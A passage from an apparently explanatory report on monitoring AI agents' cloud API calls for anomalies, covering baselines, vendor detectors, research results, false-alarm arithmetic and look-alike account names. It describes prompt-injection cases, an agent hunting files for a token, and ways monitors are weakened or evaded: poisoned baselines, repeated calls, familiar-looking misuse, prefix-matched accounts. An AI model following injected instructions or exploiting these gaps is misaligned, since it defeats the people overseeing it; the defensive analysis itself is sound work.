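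Results may be weaker with AI agents. Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences to be stable because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places in it. An agent's model chooses each call as it goes. *TraceAegis* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies in agents' tool calls, gives the example of a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent can correctly consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

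*TraceAegis* therefore looks for smaller groups of calls whose order stays the same across normal runs. It arranges these groups in a hierarchy and checks whether each new run fits it. In the medical example, the two opening steps are the same in both runs, so a detector could require them without fixing the order of the consultations.

Sequence methods also require knowing which calls belong to the same task. If 50 copies of the billing agent work at once, the audit log mixes their calls. One copy may open an email just before another reads the customer list, creating a suspicious sequence that no copy carried out. A task or session number in the agent's own trace would solve this. Without one, counts of methods and pairs are probably more reliable than sequences.

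### Learning from similar accounts

A new account has no history to compare with, so "agent-billing" would score 10 bits on every method on its first day. A threshold of 9 bits would therefore raise an alert on its first call, even a routine one. With a threshold of 13 bits, a never-used method would not raise an alert until the account had made more than 7,192 calls. At 100 calls a day, a thief could use any permission on the account for its first 71 days without an alert.

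One option is to treat the first few weeks as a learning period. Microsoft says Sentinel, its security-monitoring product, usually needs 7 to 14 days of steady data to establish baselines for Amazon accounts. The account still needs some protection during that time, and a fixed list of forbidden or sensitive methods can provide it from the first day because the list doesn't depend on history.

Another option is to borrow history from similar accounts. The smoothing constant assumes that every method is equally likely before the account makes any calls. A detector can replace that assumption with the habits of the account's peers:

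p = (n + Kq) / (N + K)

Here q is the estimated probability of the method among the peers, and K is the number of calls the peer history counts as. Suppose the company launches a second billing agent and uses the probabilities from "agent-billing" for q, with K = 1,000. On the first day, the most common method scores 1 bit and a method that "agent-billing" has never called scores 13.3 bits. After the new agent has made 1,000 calls, its own history and the borrowed history count equally.

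Peer comparison is also useful for older accounts. Microsoft's Sentinel reference page describes separate checks for whether an action is new or uncommon for the user, uncommon among the user's peers, and new or uncommon in the organisation. Microsoft recommends combining these signals instead of raising an alert on each one. Its example rule for unusual logins requires the country to be new for the user and uncommon in the organisation, and the internet provider to be new to the organisation. Requiring all three should reduce false alarms, but it would miss a thief who used a provider already seen in the organisation.

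An agent account's most natural peers are accounts that run the same software for different teams. If the company gives all its billing agents a new model, their calls may change together, and peer comparison would correctly treat the change as shared. But a hidden instruction in a document that all the agents read could also change their behaviour together, and peer comparison would then make the attack look normal. Peer comparison should therefore supplement each account's own history rather than replace it.

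### Profiling the user, the agent and the organisation

An agent's behaviour depends partly on who is using it. Suppose 40 clerks use the billing agent, which reads about 500 customer records a day. If one clerk who usually needs five records asks for 100, the agent's total may still look normal, and the request stands out only when compared with that clerk's own history.

The opposite can happen with prompt injection. The clerk asks a typical question, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to read a table it has never used. Comparing that read with the agent's past calls reveals the departure.

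*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a detector that Salesforce's security data science team built for cases like these. It monitors what agents do without reading customers' prompts. A wiki page about the talk, *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, adds that the system profiles the user, the agent and the customer organisation, then combines the results.

According to the wiki page, useful measurements include how many tables, columns and records an agent touches, and whether it reads fields that people rarely use. The system updates each baseline daily and measures departures from it in standard deviations. For example, if an agent reads an average of 500 records a day with a standard deviation of 50, a day with 750 records is five standard deviations above normal. This method catches changes in volume that a first-seen rule would miss.

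The Salesforce team also tried scoring the complexity of each database query, but this failed because agents write their own queries. A query's complexity often reflected the agent's design and was weak evidence of bad intent. Other measurements borrowed from systems that monitor people could have the same problem.

According to the wiki page, agents are more predictable than people because their logic is usually built for a particular job. This is plausible for a narrow agent, though agents could still be less predictable than scripts. But the page gives no figures comparing false alarms for people and agents.

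It also claims that simultaneous anomalies in the user, agent and organisation are almost impossible by chance. This would be true only if the three were independent, and they are not. If a company starts using its billing agent for tax reports, the clerk, the agent and the company may all depart from their histories at once. Simultaneous anomalies therefore suggest that something has changed, but the change may be legitimate.

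This approach also needs a log that connects the user to the agent and the agent to each call. If the audit log lists only the agent, the company has to add the user's name from its own records.

### How far back to look

A short history window makes occasional work look new. The table shows how many alerts a first-seen rule would raise each year for a method used only in a regular job, excluding the one for the job's first run. It assumes a 365-day year and that the job counts as new if the gap since its last run is longer than the window.

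| Job | 5-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the first of each month | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| On the first of each quarter | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 30-day window is an easy mistake to make. Seven months have 31 days, so a monthly job's previous call can fall outside the window, and its next call then triggers an alert. A 35-day window would remove those alerts.

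Longer windows take more computing power to search, and Elastic describes 14 days as a balance between coverage and computing load in one of its examples. Longer windows also include calls that the agent no longer makes. If the billing agent stopped doing payroll work in June, a payroll read in October would still count as familiar under a 180-day window.

Different fields may need different windows. Microsoft uses 180 days to decide whether a user has performed an action before, 90 days for countries and 30 days for browsers. It uses 10 days to decide whether an action is uncommon for that user, and 7 days to look for an unusual burst of activity. Microsoft doesn't explain these choices on its reference page, but the shorter window for browsers makes sense if people change browsers more often than duties.

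Changing an agent's model can make its old history misleading at any window length. The owner could then start a new baseline and use the old one as peer history with a low weight. The old calls would still affect the scores, but the new model's calls would soon dominate.

### When misuse becomes part of the baseline

A detector that learns from past calls will also learn from any calls an intruder made during the recorded period. For example, a Salesforce customer that began recording a baseline during the Drift intrusion could have recorded the intruder's exports as normal.

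Misuse can also enter an established baseline. With the first-seen rule, the first suspicious call raises an alert and then becomes part of the history, so the next one raises no alert, even if nobody has looked at the first. A rarity score falls more gradually, but an attacker who makes many calls can lower it quickly if the detector updates its counts after every call. For "agent-billing", a never-used method starts at 13.3 bits. It scores 9.8 bits after 10 calls and 6.6 after 100, not far above the methods the agent uses several times a day.

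The remedy is to keep flagged calls out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. This creates more work, because a legitimate new method will keep raising alerts until a person approves it. Elastic's rules have a setting that groups repeated alerts, which makes them easier to manage. A fixed delay before new calls enter the baseline would also help, but only if someone discovers the misuse during the delay.

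An owner can avoid some of the problem by building the first baseline from supervised tests, as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages. For a billing agent, the owner could run typical requests in a test environment and record the calls. As long as the environment was secure, the record would contain none of a thief's activity. It would also omit any legitimate task the owner forgot to include, and those tasks would cause false alarms later.

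Microsoft warns that legitimate but unusual activity, such as migrations, incident response and large-scale maintenance, can also temporarily distort a baseline. If an agent spends a week moving files to a new system, the owner may want to exclude that week from the baseline. Otherwise, large exports could look normal for the next three months.

### Several programs in one history

When agents share an account, one agent's routine calls can lower the rarity score of another agent's unusual call. Suppose a payroll agent shared the billing agent's account and made 9,000 calls, including 3,000 reads of salary records. The billing agent's first read of a salary record would then score 2.7 bits, instead of the 13.3 it would score on an account of its own.

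Extra programs on a shared account also cause false alarms, because a new task for either agent can raise an alert. If the two agents have different keys, a detector can build a baseline for each key. Otherwise, the owner may need to give each program its own account.

One agent can also have several baselines. Microsoft builds one for each data source, so an agent that works in both Amazon's cloud and Google's has two unlinked baselines. If it reads a file in one cloud and sends it out through the other, each call may look routine against its own baseline. Someone has to link the two accounts before a detector can flag the combination as new.

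## What existing detectors watch for and how well they work

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell detectors that compare an account's activity with its past activity, so a company can buy a baseline instead of building one. All three now also offer detections aimed at AI agents or the models behind them. The table lists the detections most relevant to a service account that does something new. Google and Amazon call an alert a "finding".

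| Detection | What sets it off | Log it uses | Default severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: New API Method | An account's first administrative action of a kind, or its first in a while | Admin activity | Low in Google's example |
| Google: agent's unauthorised call | An agent's account makes an unauthorised call to an outside project | Admin Activity | Low |
| Google: agent's self-investigation | An agent's account looks up its own permissions | Data Access, for the permissions service | Low if authorised, High if not |
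| Google: agent's token fetch | An agent fetches a service account token | The agent's runtime logs | Low |
| Microsoft: unfamiliar resource access | An agent targets resources it does not usually access | Activity in Microsoft Entra ID | None listed |
| Amazon: anomalous behaviour | An unusual API request of a kind that attackers use | CloudTrail management events | Low, Medium or High |
| Amazon: anomalous model invocation | An account uses an AI model in an unusual way | CloudTrail events from Amazon's AI services | Low |

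### Google's "New API Method" finding

"New API Method" is Google Cloud's version of the first-seen rule. It flags an account whose administrative activity is new in an organisation, folder or project, or has not appeared there "in a while", according to Google Cloud's *Persistence* page on the finding. Google does not say how long "a while" is, so a customer cannot predict whether a quarterly job would trigger it every time.

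The billing agent's first deletion of a storage bucket could trigger this finding, because deleting a bucket is an administrative action. Its first read of a payroll file probably could not, because Google records reads of stored data in the Data Access log instead. Customers don't have to turn on the Admin Activity log and cannot disable it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*, which covers the service that produces the finding.

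Google Cloud says a finding generally appears less than 15 minutes after the log entry that triggers it. In its published example of "New API Method", the delay is about 66 seconds. Even that would be too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds by Crane's account, but it would be fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that lasts days, like the one through Drift.

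The example finding has Low severity, so a team that sends only Medium and High alerts to its on-call staff would not see it promptly. By contrast, Google Cloud assigns High severity by default when an account that has been inactive for more than 180 days takes an action. Both rules depend on the account's history, and Google does not explain why their severities differ. The difference would make sense if active accounts often do new things and inactive ones rarely come back into use.

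### Google's findings for AI agents

Google also has findings for agents that run on Agent Runtime, its agent hosting service. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists two groups, one from audit logs and the agent's own logs, and the other from the programs running alongside the agent in its container. An agent on a company's own server would get neither, though Google's general findings would still apply to its service account.

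Some of the log-based findings relate closely to unusual API calls. One flags an agent's account that makes an unauthorised call to a project outside its own. Another flags an account that looks up its own roles and permissions, which a thief might do to learn what a stolen credential can access. Careful software might also check its permissions before starting a task. Google sets the severity at Low if the request was authorised and High if it was not. This finding needs a Data Access log, so it may not work if the customer has not enabled that log.

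The third flags an agent that fetches a service account token from a metadata server, a local service that supplies programs with credentials. Programs on Google Cloud routinely get their tokens this way. The finding's name includes "anomalous", so Google presumably applies some further test to separate suspicious fetches from routine ones, but the description does not state it.

The three descriptions cover particular actions that could be suspicious even if the agent has done them before, and none mentions the account's past calls. Rules like these can work on an account's first day, and an intruder cannot make an action look normal by repeating it. But the rules cannot flag an ordinary API method that is new for the agent.

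Several of the agent findings resemble older ones for all service accounts. Google Cloud's *Discovery* page on unauthorised service account calls describes the same kind of cross-project call, also at Low severity. An analyst can at least learn from the agent version that an AI agent was involved, which is hard to learn from the audit log.

Google reserves higher severities for more specific signs of trouble. It assigns Medium severity to a finding that an agent repeatedly got permission errors while attempting changes across several methods and services. It assigns High severity to a finding that an agent copied data from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, to a table outside the organisation.

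The container-based detectors could catch activity that an audit log would miss. One flags commands that search for private keys or passwords. Crane says Cursor hunted through files for a token, and this detector might have caught that if Cursor had run on Google's service and searched with such a command. The monitoring program can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss activity at the beginning of a run.

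Google Cloud has changed these findings several times, according to its *Security Command Center release notes*. It introduced the agent service as a preview in November 2025, renamed its rules for AI control-plane activity in March 2026 and added more agent findings in April. In August it added detectors for malicious "skills", which are add-on capabilities for agents. Google's late-August documentation still labelled the log-based agent findings as previews. A team that filters alerts by rule name should check that its filters still work after the March renaming.

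### Microsoft's agent detections

Microsoft's detections are part of Entra ID, its service for identities and sign-ins. They apply to agents that use Microsoft's own system of agent identities. Microsoft builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and lists six kinds of risk:

- The agent targets resources it does not usually access.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to access resources for which it has no authorisation.
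- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers risky.
- Its activity matches a known attack pattern.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

Only the detections for unfamiliar resources and sign-in spikes clearly depend on the agent's own history. The last item on the list records a decision a person has already made, so it cannot be the first warning.

In the May 2026 documentation, all six detections were offline, which in Entra means Microsoft calculates the risk after the sign-in. A company can use the result to block later access, but the agent has already reached the unfamiliar resource by then.

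Entra ID is also poorly suited to detecting new API methods, because it handles the sign-in, while the service the agent signs in to handles the calls that follow. If the billing agent already has access to a document store and deletes a file there for the first time, Entra would probably still classify the resource as familiar.

Microsoft evidently expects its detections to flag some legitimate agents, because its product has a "Confirm safe" button for false positives. Yet its guidance on blocking risky agents rates the impact on users as low because "legitimate agents are unaffected", which could be true only if there were no false positives. An administrator who presses "Confirm safe" also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, so pressing it by mistake could hide a later intrusion.

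The most recent change appears to concern licences. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced that the plans would start rolling out in July and would not change customers' policies.

### Amazon's two baselines

GuardDuty, the threat detector of Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a machine-learning model to evaluate the API requests in a customer's account. The model considers who made the request, where it came from and which API it used. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes eight anomalous-behaviour findings, one for each of eight attack stages:

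| Stage | Example of a request | Default severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | List access keys | Low |
| Initial access | Start a session | Medium |
| Credential access | Read a stored secret | Medium |
| Persistence | Create an access key | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Add a user to a group | Medium |
| Defence evasion | Stop logging | Medium |
| Exfiltration | Create a snapshot of stored data | High |
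| Impact | Delete a network security group | High |

Rarity scores rate a harmless first call the same as a destructive one. GuardDuty addresses this weakness by basing severity on the kind of request, though the request must still be unusual.

The findings use CloudTrail management events, which cover operations such as creating, changing and deleting resources. AWS specifies that the exfiltration finding covers only management operations, so it could flag an unusual database snapshot, but detecting a thief who downloaded payroll files one by one would require a different detector. The credential-access finding could flag the agent if it read the payroll system's password from AWS's secret store.

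AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* (July 2026) describes a newer GuardDuty baseline for each identity and each AWS account that calls a model through Amazon's AI services. The baseline includes the model, the API method, the network address and its owner, and the client software. A call from a new address, or to a model the identity has never used, can produce a low-severity finding.

This baseline would help detect someone using a stolen credential to run models at the company's expense. A related finding is triggered by unusual amounts of text going into or out of a model, combined with other unusual signals. Neither is likely to help much with prompt injection. When a hidden instruction makes the billing agent read payroll files, the agent may still call its usual model from its usual address, and only the calls that follow are different.

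AWS also has a finding for direct prompt injection, in which an attacker puts the malicious instruction in the prompt itself. The finding works only if the customer has configured a separate filter. It may not cover an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the agent reads that instruction in a document rather than in a prompt from the attacker.

### What the providers publish about accuracy

None of the three providers gives a false-alarm rate or a detection rate in its reference pages for these detections. The closest is a January 2026 entry in Google Cloud's release notes, which reports better accuracy and fewer false positives for a prompt-injection filter in two regions but gives no figures.

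Customers' accounts behave so differently that a single rate would mean little, but a provider could publish the range across its customers or the share of findings that customers dismiss. Without such figures, a buyer has to test the detectors on its own logs or rely on research into similar methods.

### A graph network on real cloud logs

The best available research used real logs. For *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, researchers from the security company CrowdStrike collected 60 days of CloudTrail logs from five organisations. They represented accounts and resources as points in a graph and calls as lines between them. A neural network learned which calls to expect, then scored each new call by how well it fitted the learned pattern.

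The researchers trained it on the first 95% of each log and tested it on the rest, or about three days. For comparison, they wrote a detector that combined simple counts with signs of trouble, such as access errors and bursts of activity. A cloud security expert then graded every alert from both systems. Added up across the five organisations, the grades were:

| Expert's grade | Graph network | Rule-based detector |
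| --- | --- | --- |
| Info (no apparent security risk) | 942 | 3,282 |
| Low | 114 | 75 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 |
| High or critical | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1,066 | 3,358 |

The graph network raised about a third as many alerts and found ten events of medium or higher risk, compared with one. But 88% of its alerts were false positives under the researchers' definition, which counts every "Info" alert as false. All ten of the more serious events came from two of the five organisations.

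The most serious alerts involved accounts that used third-party programs to connect to Amazon storage as a network drive and made destructive API calls. The expert judged these events highly suspicious, but the study does not confirm that any was an attack. One person graded all the alerts, so another reviewer might have graded them differently, particularly in the "Low" category.

The workload also varied between organisations. The abstract reports about one alert an hour, which is roughly right for four of them. The largest organisation had 807 alerts in three days, or about 11 an hour. These are grouped alerts, each of which can cover half an hour of similar events.

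The study cannot show how much misuse the system missed, because the expert reviewed only calls that at least one detector had flagged. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend regularly checking a random sample of unflagged events. They also excluded any log entry that did not name its resource in a standard field, so the system could not detect misuse in those entries.

The researchers do not mention AI agents. Most of the flagged accounts they describe seemed to belong to people, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents' service accounts.

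### A graph network on synthetic logs

*Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access Management* (Madireddy, 2025) reports much better results for another graph network. It caught 91% of malicious events (recall), and 93% of its alerts were correct (precision). It wrongly flagged 4% of harmless events (the false-positive rate). The best of three comparison models had 83% recall, 88% precision and a 7% false-positive rate.

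The abstract mentions real-world data, but the experimental set-up describes only synthetic logs, which simulate 30 days of activity by 500 users across 60 roles and 300 resources. One simulated attack involves a compromised service account, but there is no mention of AI agents.

The high precision also depends on how common attacks were in the test. If m is the malicious share of events, the three published figures imply:

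0.93 = 0.91m / (0.91m + 0.04(1 − m))

This gives m ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of the test events were apparently malicious. The figures for the three comparison models imply shares between 36% and 38%. Malicious events would be a tiny share of a real company's log, so the same model would produce far more false alarms for each correct one.

### Rules for what an API call should require

*MINES* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions that should hold whenever a program makes a particular call, instead of learning which calls are common. For example, a refund should require an order whose status is "paid". A language model proposes these rules from descriptions of an application's API and database. The system then tests them on normal logs and revises or discards any rule that raises a false alarm.

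The main test used two open-source web applications, a train-ticket system and a smaller one called NiceFish. The applications were real, but the researchers generated the traffic with scripts and a language model, so they knew which logs contained attacks without needing an expert to label them.

| Method | Precision, train tickets | Recall, train tickets | Precision, NiceFish | Recall, NiceFish |
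| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogRobust | 12.0% | 65.0% | 20.7% | 54.0% |
| LogFormer | 27.2% | 76.4% | 30.1% | 70.2% |
| WebNorm | 100% | 70.4% | 100% | 75.0% |
| MINES | 100% | 94.8% | 100% | 91.7% |

LogRobust and LogFormer are neural networks that classify logs, while WebNorm learns rules from the logs themselves. MINES had 100% recall on attacks that the researchers created by inserting abnormal values into normal logs. On attacks they scripted by hand, its recall was 89.6% for the train-ticket system and 83.4% for NiceFish. The hand-scripted results are probably a better guide to real attacks. A separate comparison of language models gives overall recall on NiceFish as 83.3%, a difference the paper does not explain.

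The perfect precision comes from a small test, with only about 590 groups of 20 normal logs across the two applications. With no false alarms in 590 groups, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5% per group. A company with 50,000 calls a day would have 2,500 groups, so it could still get up to about 13 false alarms a day.

This evaluation came closest of the three to including agent traffic. A language model chose the actions that produced the normal test logs, based on screenshots and task descriptions. The rules raised no false alarms on those logs, which is mildly encouraging for monitoring agents. But the model was imitating a person using a website, not calling cloud APIs through a service account.

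### Why most alerts will be false

A detector can make very few mistakes per call and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because intrusions are so rare among logged events that even a tiny error rate on harmless events can produce far more alerts than the intrusions do. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999).

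The invented account "agent-billing" used nine methods only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a first-seen rule would raise one alert for every 1,000 of its calls, or one every ten days. That is easy to manage for one account, but a company with 500 such accounts, each making 100 calls a day, would get 50 alerts a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than eight hours a day. If there is also one real misuse a month and it sets off one alert, 1 alert in 1,501 is real.

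The calculation assumes that all 500 accounts resemble "agent-billing", that their work stays the same, and that the misuse involves a method new to the account. Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the example | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 50 | 0.07% |
| Ten misuses a month instead of one | 50 | 0.7% |
| 90 once-used methods per account instead of nine | 500 | 0.007% |
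| Alert only on sensitive methods, if these are 1 in 20 of the new ones | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| Alert only if the network is also new, if this is true of 1 in 100 legitimate first calls | 0.5 | 6.3% |

The last two rows show why it helps to combine novelty with another sign of danger, but this works only if the misuse also meets the stricter condition. The rule in the last row would miss an agent that follows a hidden instruction, because the agent makes its calls from the usual network.

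The company's accounts make 1.5 million calls a month, and the first-seen rule raises a false alarm on about one in every 1,000, or about 1,500 a month. For half the alerts to be real, the rule would have to cut that to one a month without missing the misuse.

The same arithmetic applies to Madireddy's result. At 50,000 calls a day, a 4% false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 66,000 for each misuse caught. Precision would fall from 93% to nearly zero, even if the model worked as well on real logs as on synthetic ones.

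In the CrowdStrike study, by contrast, the expert graded about 12% of the graph network's alerts "Low" or higher. This does not contradict the calculation, because the expert was grading how risky an event looked, while the calculation counts only actual misuse.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how regular an agent's calls are. The wiki page about Salesforce's detector describes agents as more predictable than people, who change duties, travel and work odd hours. Otsuka and colleagues stress how much an agent's behaviour can vary, but they compare agents with conventional software, so both could be right.

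There is little direct evidence. The CrowdStrike study found that most of the suspicious accounts it describes seemed to belong to people, which fits with software behaving more regularly than people. But the researchers did not separate agents from scripts. Their expert was also grading risk, so the result may only mean that people do riskier things by hand.

Models differed sharply in the experiments by Parkinson and colleagues, so an agent could be fairly regular for months and then change abruptly when its owner replaces the model.

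Agents that share a model can all change their behavior on the same day, which people rarely do. If a new model led each of the 500 accounts to call two new methods on its first day, the company would get 1,000 alerts instead of 50.

A narrow agent whose model and tools stay fixed is probably more predictable than a person, but a general-purpose agent that takes any request may well not be. An owner can check by comparing the share of agents' and employees' calls that went to methods used only once. If that share is 0.1% for the company's agents and 0.5% for its employees, a rule that alerts on first-seen methods should raise about a fifth as many false alarms per call on the agents.

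### Misuse that consists of familiar calls

All of these calculations concern misuse that looks new. A history-based detector scores each call using the fields in its log entry and the calls that came before it. If a thief's call matches one of the agent's normal calls in both respects, the two get the same score, so any threshold that flags the thief's call also flags the agent's. A more advanced model cannot solve this, because it would receive the same inputs for both calls.

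In the CrowdStrike study, someone deleted a storage bucket by hand from a browser, and the expert graded the event as a medium risk. The simpler rule-based detector caught it, but the graph network treated the deletion as a repeat because the same account had recently performed several other operations on the same bucket. The log recorded the deletion, but the network's features did not capture well enough how it differed from those earlier operations.

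In another case, the calls themselves did not reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on the train-ticket system in which a customer gets a refund for the same order twice. A normal refund consists of a call to look up the order and a call to refund it. The attacker repeats the refund call. WebNorm had learned that a refund must follow a lookup of the same order, and the second refund satisfied that rule.

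The second refund was wrong because the order's status was no longer "paid", which was recorded in the database but not in the API log. MINES could detect the attack because it reconstructs the database's state at the time of each call. It does this after the event, so it can reveal the second refund but not prevent it.

The billing agent could be misused in a similar way. Suppose it emails hundreds of invoices a day, and a hidden instruction makes it send one to a stranger. That call would use the same method, resource, network and client software as the others. A rule that compares each recipient with the customer's address on file would catch the email, no matter how many invoices the agent had sent before.

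MINES can miss an attack if nobody has documented the rule it breaks. In one test, an attacker set a ticket's seat class to 5, although the only valid values were 0 and 1. MINES missed the attack until the researchers added one line of documentation listing the valid values.

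## Accounts whose names resemble approved ones

A detector has to identify which account made a call before it can compare the call with that account's history. People, access policies and alert rules also have to tell accounts apart, and they often do so by name, which is unreliable when two names are similar.

Suppose the company with the billing agent also has a service account called "agent-billing-sync", which nobody approved. This is a look-alike account, meaning that its name resembles that of an approved account, "agent-billing". The cloud provider treats the two as unrelated accounts, each with its own credentials and permissions, but people or rules that check only the start of the name can confuse them.

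### Four places where a shared prefix misleads

A person reading a list of accounts can easily overlook the new one. In alphabetical order, it comes just after "agent-billing" and "agent-billing-eu", which the company approved for European invoices. A reviewer who knows the billing agent will probably assume that the account with "sync" in its name is another part of it. The word also suggests an innocent reason for the account to copy data.

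An existing access policy can give the new account access. Suppose the owner expected to add more regional agents, so the policy for the invoice bucket accepts any role whose name matches the wildcard pattern `agent-billing*`, meaning any name that starts with "agent-billing". The policy admits "agent-billing", as the owner intended, but also "agent-billing-sync" as soon as someone creates it. The log then shows a new account but no policy change.

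An alert exception can hide what the account does next. The security team may be tired of false alarms from the regional agents and add this to its first-seen rule:

```
if the account's name starts with "agent-billing":
    do not raise an alert
```

The team intended the alert exception for a few accounts it knew. The exception also covers an unapproved account with a similar name, so even that account's first deletion of a storage bucket would raise no alert.

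If the detector uses exact names, "agent-billing-sync" correctly starts with no history. But a team might combine all the regional agents into one baseline by ignoring everything after "agent-billing". The new account would then inherit the 9,000 calls that "agent-billing" made. With the rarity score from earlier, its first use of the most common method would score 1 bit, compared with 10 bits for an account with no history. Its calls would also enter the shared baseline and affect how the detector scores the approved agent.

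All four failures can happen together because they come from the same prefix match, which any name with the right opening characters passes. One such name can defeat a company's policy, alert rule and baseline, which the company may think are independent safeguards.

### Deliberate and innocent look-alikes

MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a technique called "Masquerade Account Name", in which an attacker gives an account a name that matches or resembles a legitimate one, often that of a service account for backups or other software. Some attackers first look up the existing accounts and base the new name on them. Others delete an account and create a new one with the same name.

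In one documented case, the hacking group Dragonfly made its new accounts look as if they existed to run backups, operate services or manage email. The entry doesn't include the names, so it's hard to judge how closely they resembled those of approved accounts. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, another group, Sandworm Team, created accounts called "admin" and "система", which means "system". Several other names in the entry are also generic, such as "help" and "supportaccount". A search for names similar to a company's own accounts could miss generic names like these. None of the listed cases involves an AI agent's account.

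Many similar names have an innocent explanation. MITRE ATT&CK recommends considering a naming convention, because generic names then stand out. A convention also produces groups of names with the same prefix. If a company has 25 agents and adds a copy of each in Europe, Asia and America, it may create 75 accounts with names like "agent-billing-eu". A rule that flagged every new name beginning with an approved one would raise 75 false alarms.

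Testing and replacement create more accounts with similar names. An engineer might add "agent-billing-test" for a trial, or "agent-billing2" while moving the agent to a new system. Even an unapproved account may be harmless. A colleague who needed a nightly copy of the invoices could have followed the naming convention and created "agent-billing-sync" without asking anyone.

### MITRE's detection strategy

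MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Masquerading via Account Name Similarity* (2025, DET0383) has four parts, called analytics, for different kinds of system. Each looks for new accounts with suspicious names, and three also cover renamed accounts. The table lists the logs the analytics use and the settings a security team can adjust.

| System | Log sources | Adjustable settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
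| Windows | Account-creation events (code 4720) and a list of users with creation and modification times | `SimilarityThreshold`, `MonitoredAccountList`, `TimeWindow` |
| Linux | Records of the commands that add or modify users, and the system's account files | `LevenshteinThreshold`, `AllowedSystemAccounts`, `ScriptInitiatorDetection` |
| Cloud and identity providers | Azure records of added and renamed users, and user events from Okta, a sign-in service | `RoleScope`, `NamingHeuristics` |
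| Containers | Docker records of commands that add or modify users | `ContainerContextScope`, `MasqueradePatternList` |

The two thresholds control how close a new name must be to a legitimate one to raise an alert. `MonitoredAccountList` and `AllowedSystemAccounts` list the legitimate names. `TimeWindow` links a new or renamed account to other suspicious activity around the same time, such as listing or deleting accounts. `NamingHeuristics` holds patterns for suspicious names, and `RoleScope` covers whether the new account received privileged roles at creation.

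MITRE ATT&CK gives no recommended values for the thresholds, so a team has to choose them by testing. The cloud analytic's log sources record new users, but an agent usually has a service account, a role or a service principal, so a team would have to add the events that record the creation of those. The cloud analytic also has no similarity threshold, although a team could borrow one from the Windows or Linux version.

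### Measuring how close two names are

A common way to compare names is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one name into the other.

Turning "agent-billing" into "agent-billing-sync" takes five changes, one for the hyphen and one for each of the four letters. Fewer would not be enough, because the second name is five characters longer and each change can add at most one character. When a look-alike is an approved name plus a suffix, the edit distance is always the length of the suffix.

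The table compares several invented names with "agent-billing". The edit-distance rule flags any name within two changes of it, and the prefix rule flags any longer name that begins with it.

| Name | Approved? | Edit distance | Flagged at a threshold of 2? | Flagged by prefix? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `agent-billing2` | Unknown | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `agent-billing-sync` | No | 5 | No | Yes |
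| `agent-billing-eu` | Yes | 3 | No | Yes |
| `agent-bi1ling` (with the digit 1) | No | 1 | Yes | No |
| `agent-filing` | Yes | 2 | Yes | No |

The edit-distance rule misses "agent-billing-sync". The prefix rule catches it but also flags "agent-billing-eu", which is legitimate. Raising the edit-distance threshold to five flags both names too, as would any threshold high enough to catch "agent-billing-sync", because "agent-billing-eu" is closer to the original name.

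Adjusting for length doesn't help here. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer name gives 3/16, or about 0.19, for "agent-billing-eu" and 5/18, or about 0.28, for "agent-billing-sync", so the approved account still looks more like the original.

The edit-distance rule can catch misspellings and swapped characters that a prefix rule misses. But it also flags "agent-filing", an unrelated agent that files tax returns. A higher threshold would flag more unrelated names, such as "agent-mailing", which is three changes away. Neither rule would flag "billing-agent", although a person could easily confuse it with the approved account.

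A person or a loosely written rule might confuse two accounts with similar names, which is a good reason to find out who created the newer one and why. A team can't tell from a name, similar or not, whether anyone approved the account or whether its creator meant harm, and a closer match isn't necessarily more suspicious. To find out whether an account was approved, the team needs to check it against a register of approved accounts.

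### Wildcards that admit the wrong account

Access policies are the most serious of the four places, because a confusing name can give an account permissions. The invoice policy above accepted `agent-billing*`. Changing the pattern to `agent-billing-*` would still let "agent-billing-sync" match, because names can contain hyphens. The policy has to list "agent-billing" and "agent-billing-eu" in full.

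The same fault occurs in the rules that let GitHub workflows access a company's cloud. Workflows are automated jobs that GitHub runs for a code repository, and they may need cloud access to deploy software. Many companies use OpenID Connect (OIDC) to avoid storing a long-lived key. With OIDC, GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived signed token, which the workflow exchanges for temporary cloud credentials.

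The token has a field called the subject, which identifies the repository by its organisation and name. It may end with a branch, such as "main". The cloud role has a trust policy that says which subjects it accepts. For an invented company called Northwind, the policy could contain any of these patterns:

| Pattern for the subject | What it accepts |
| --- | --- |
| `repo:northwind/billing:ref:refs/heads/main` | One branch of the billing repository |
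| `repo:northwind/billing:*` | Any workflow in the billing repository |
| `repo:northwind/billing*` | Also workflows in "billing-sync" and other Northwind repositories that begin with "billing" |
| `repo:northwind/*` | Any repository in the Northwind organisation |
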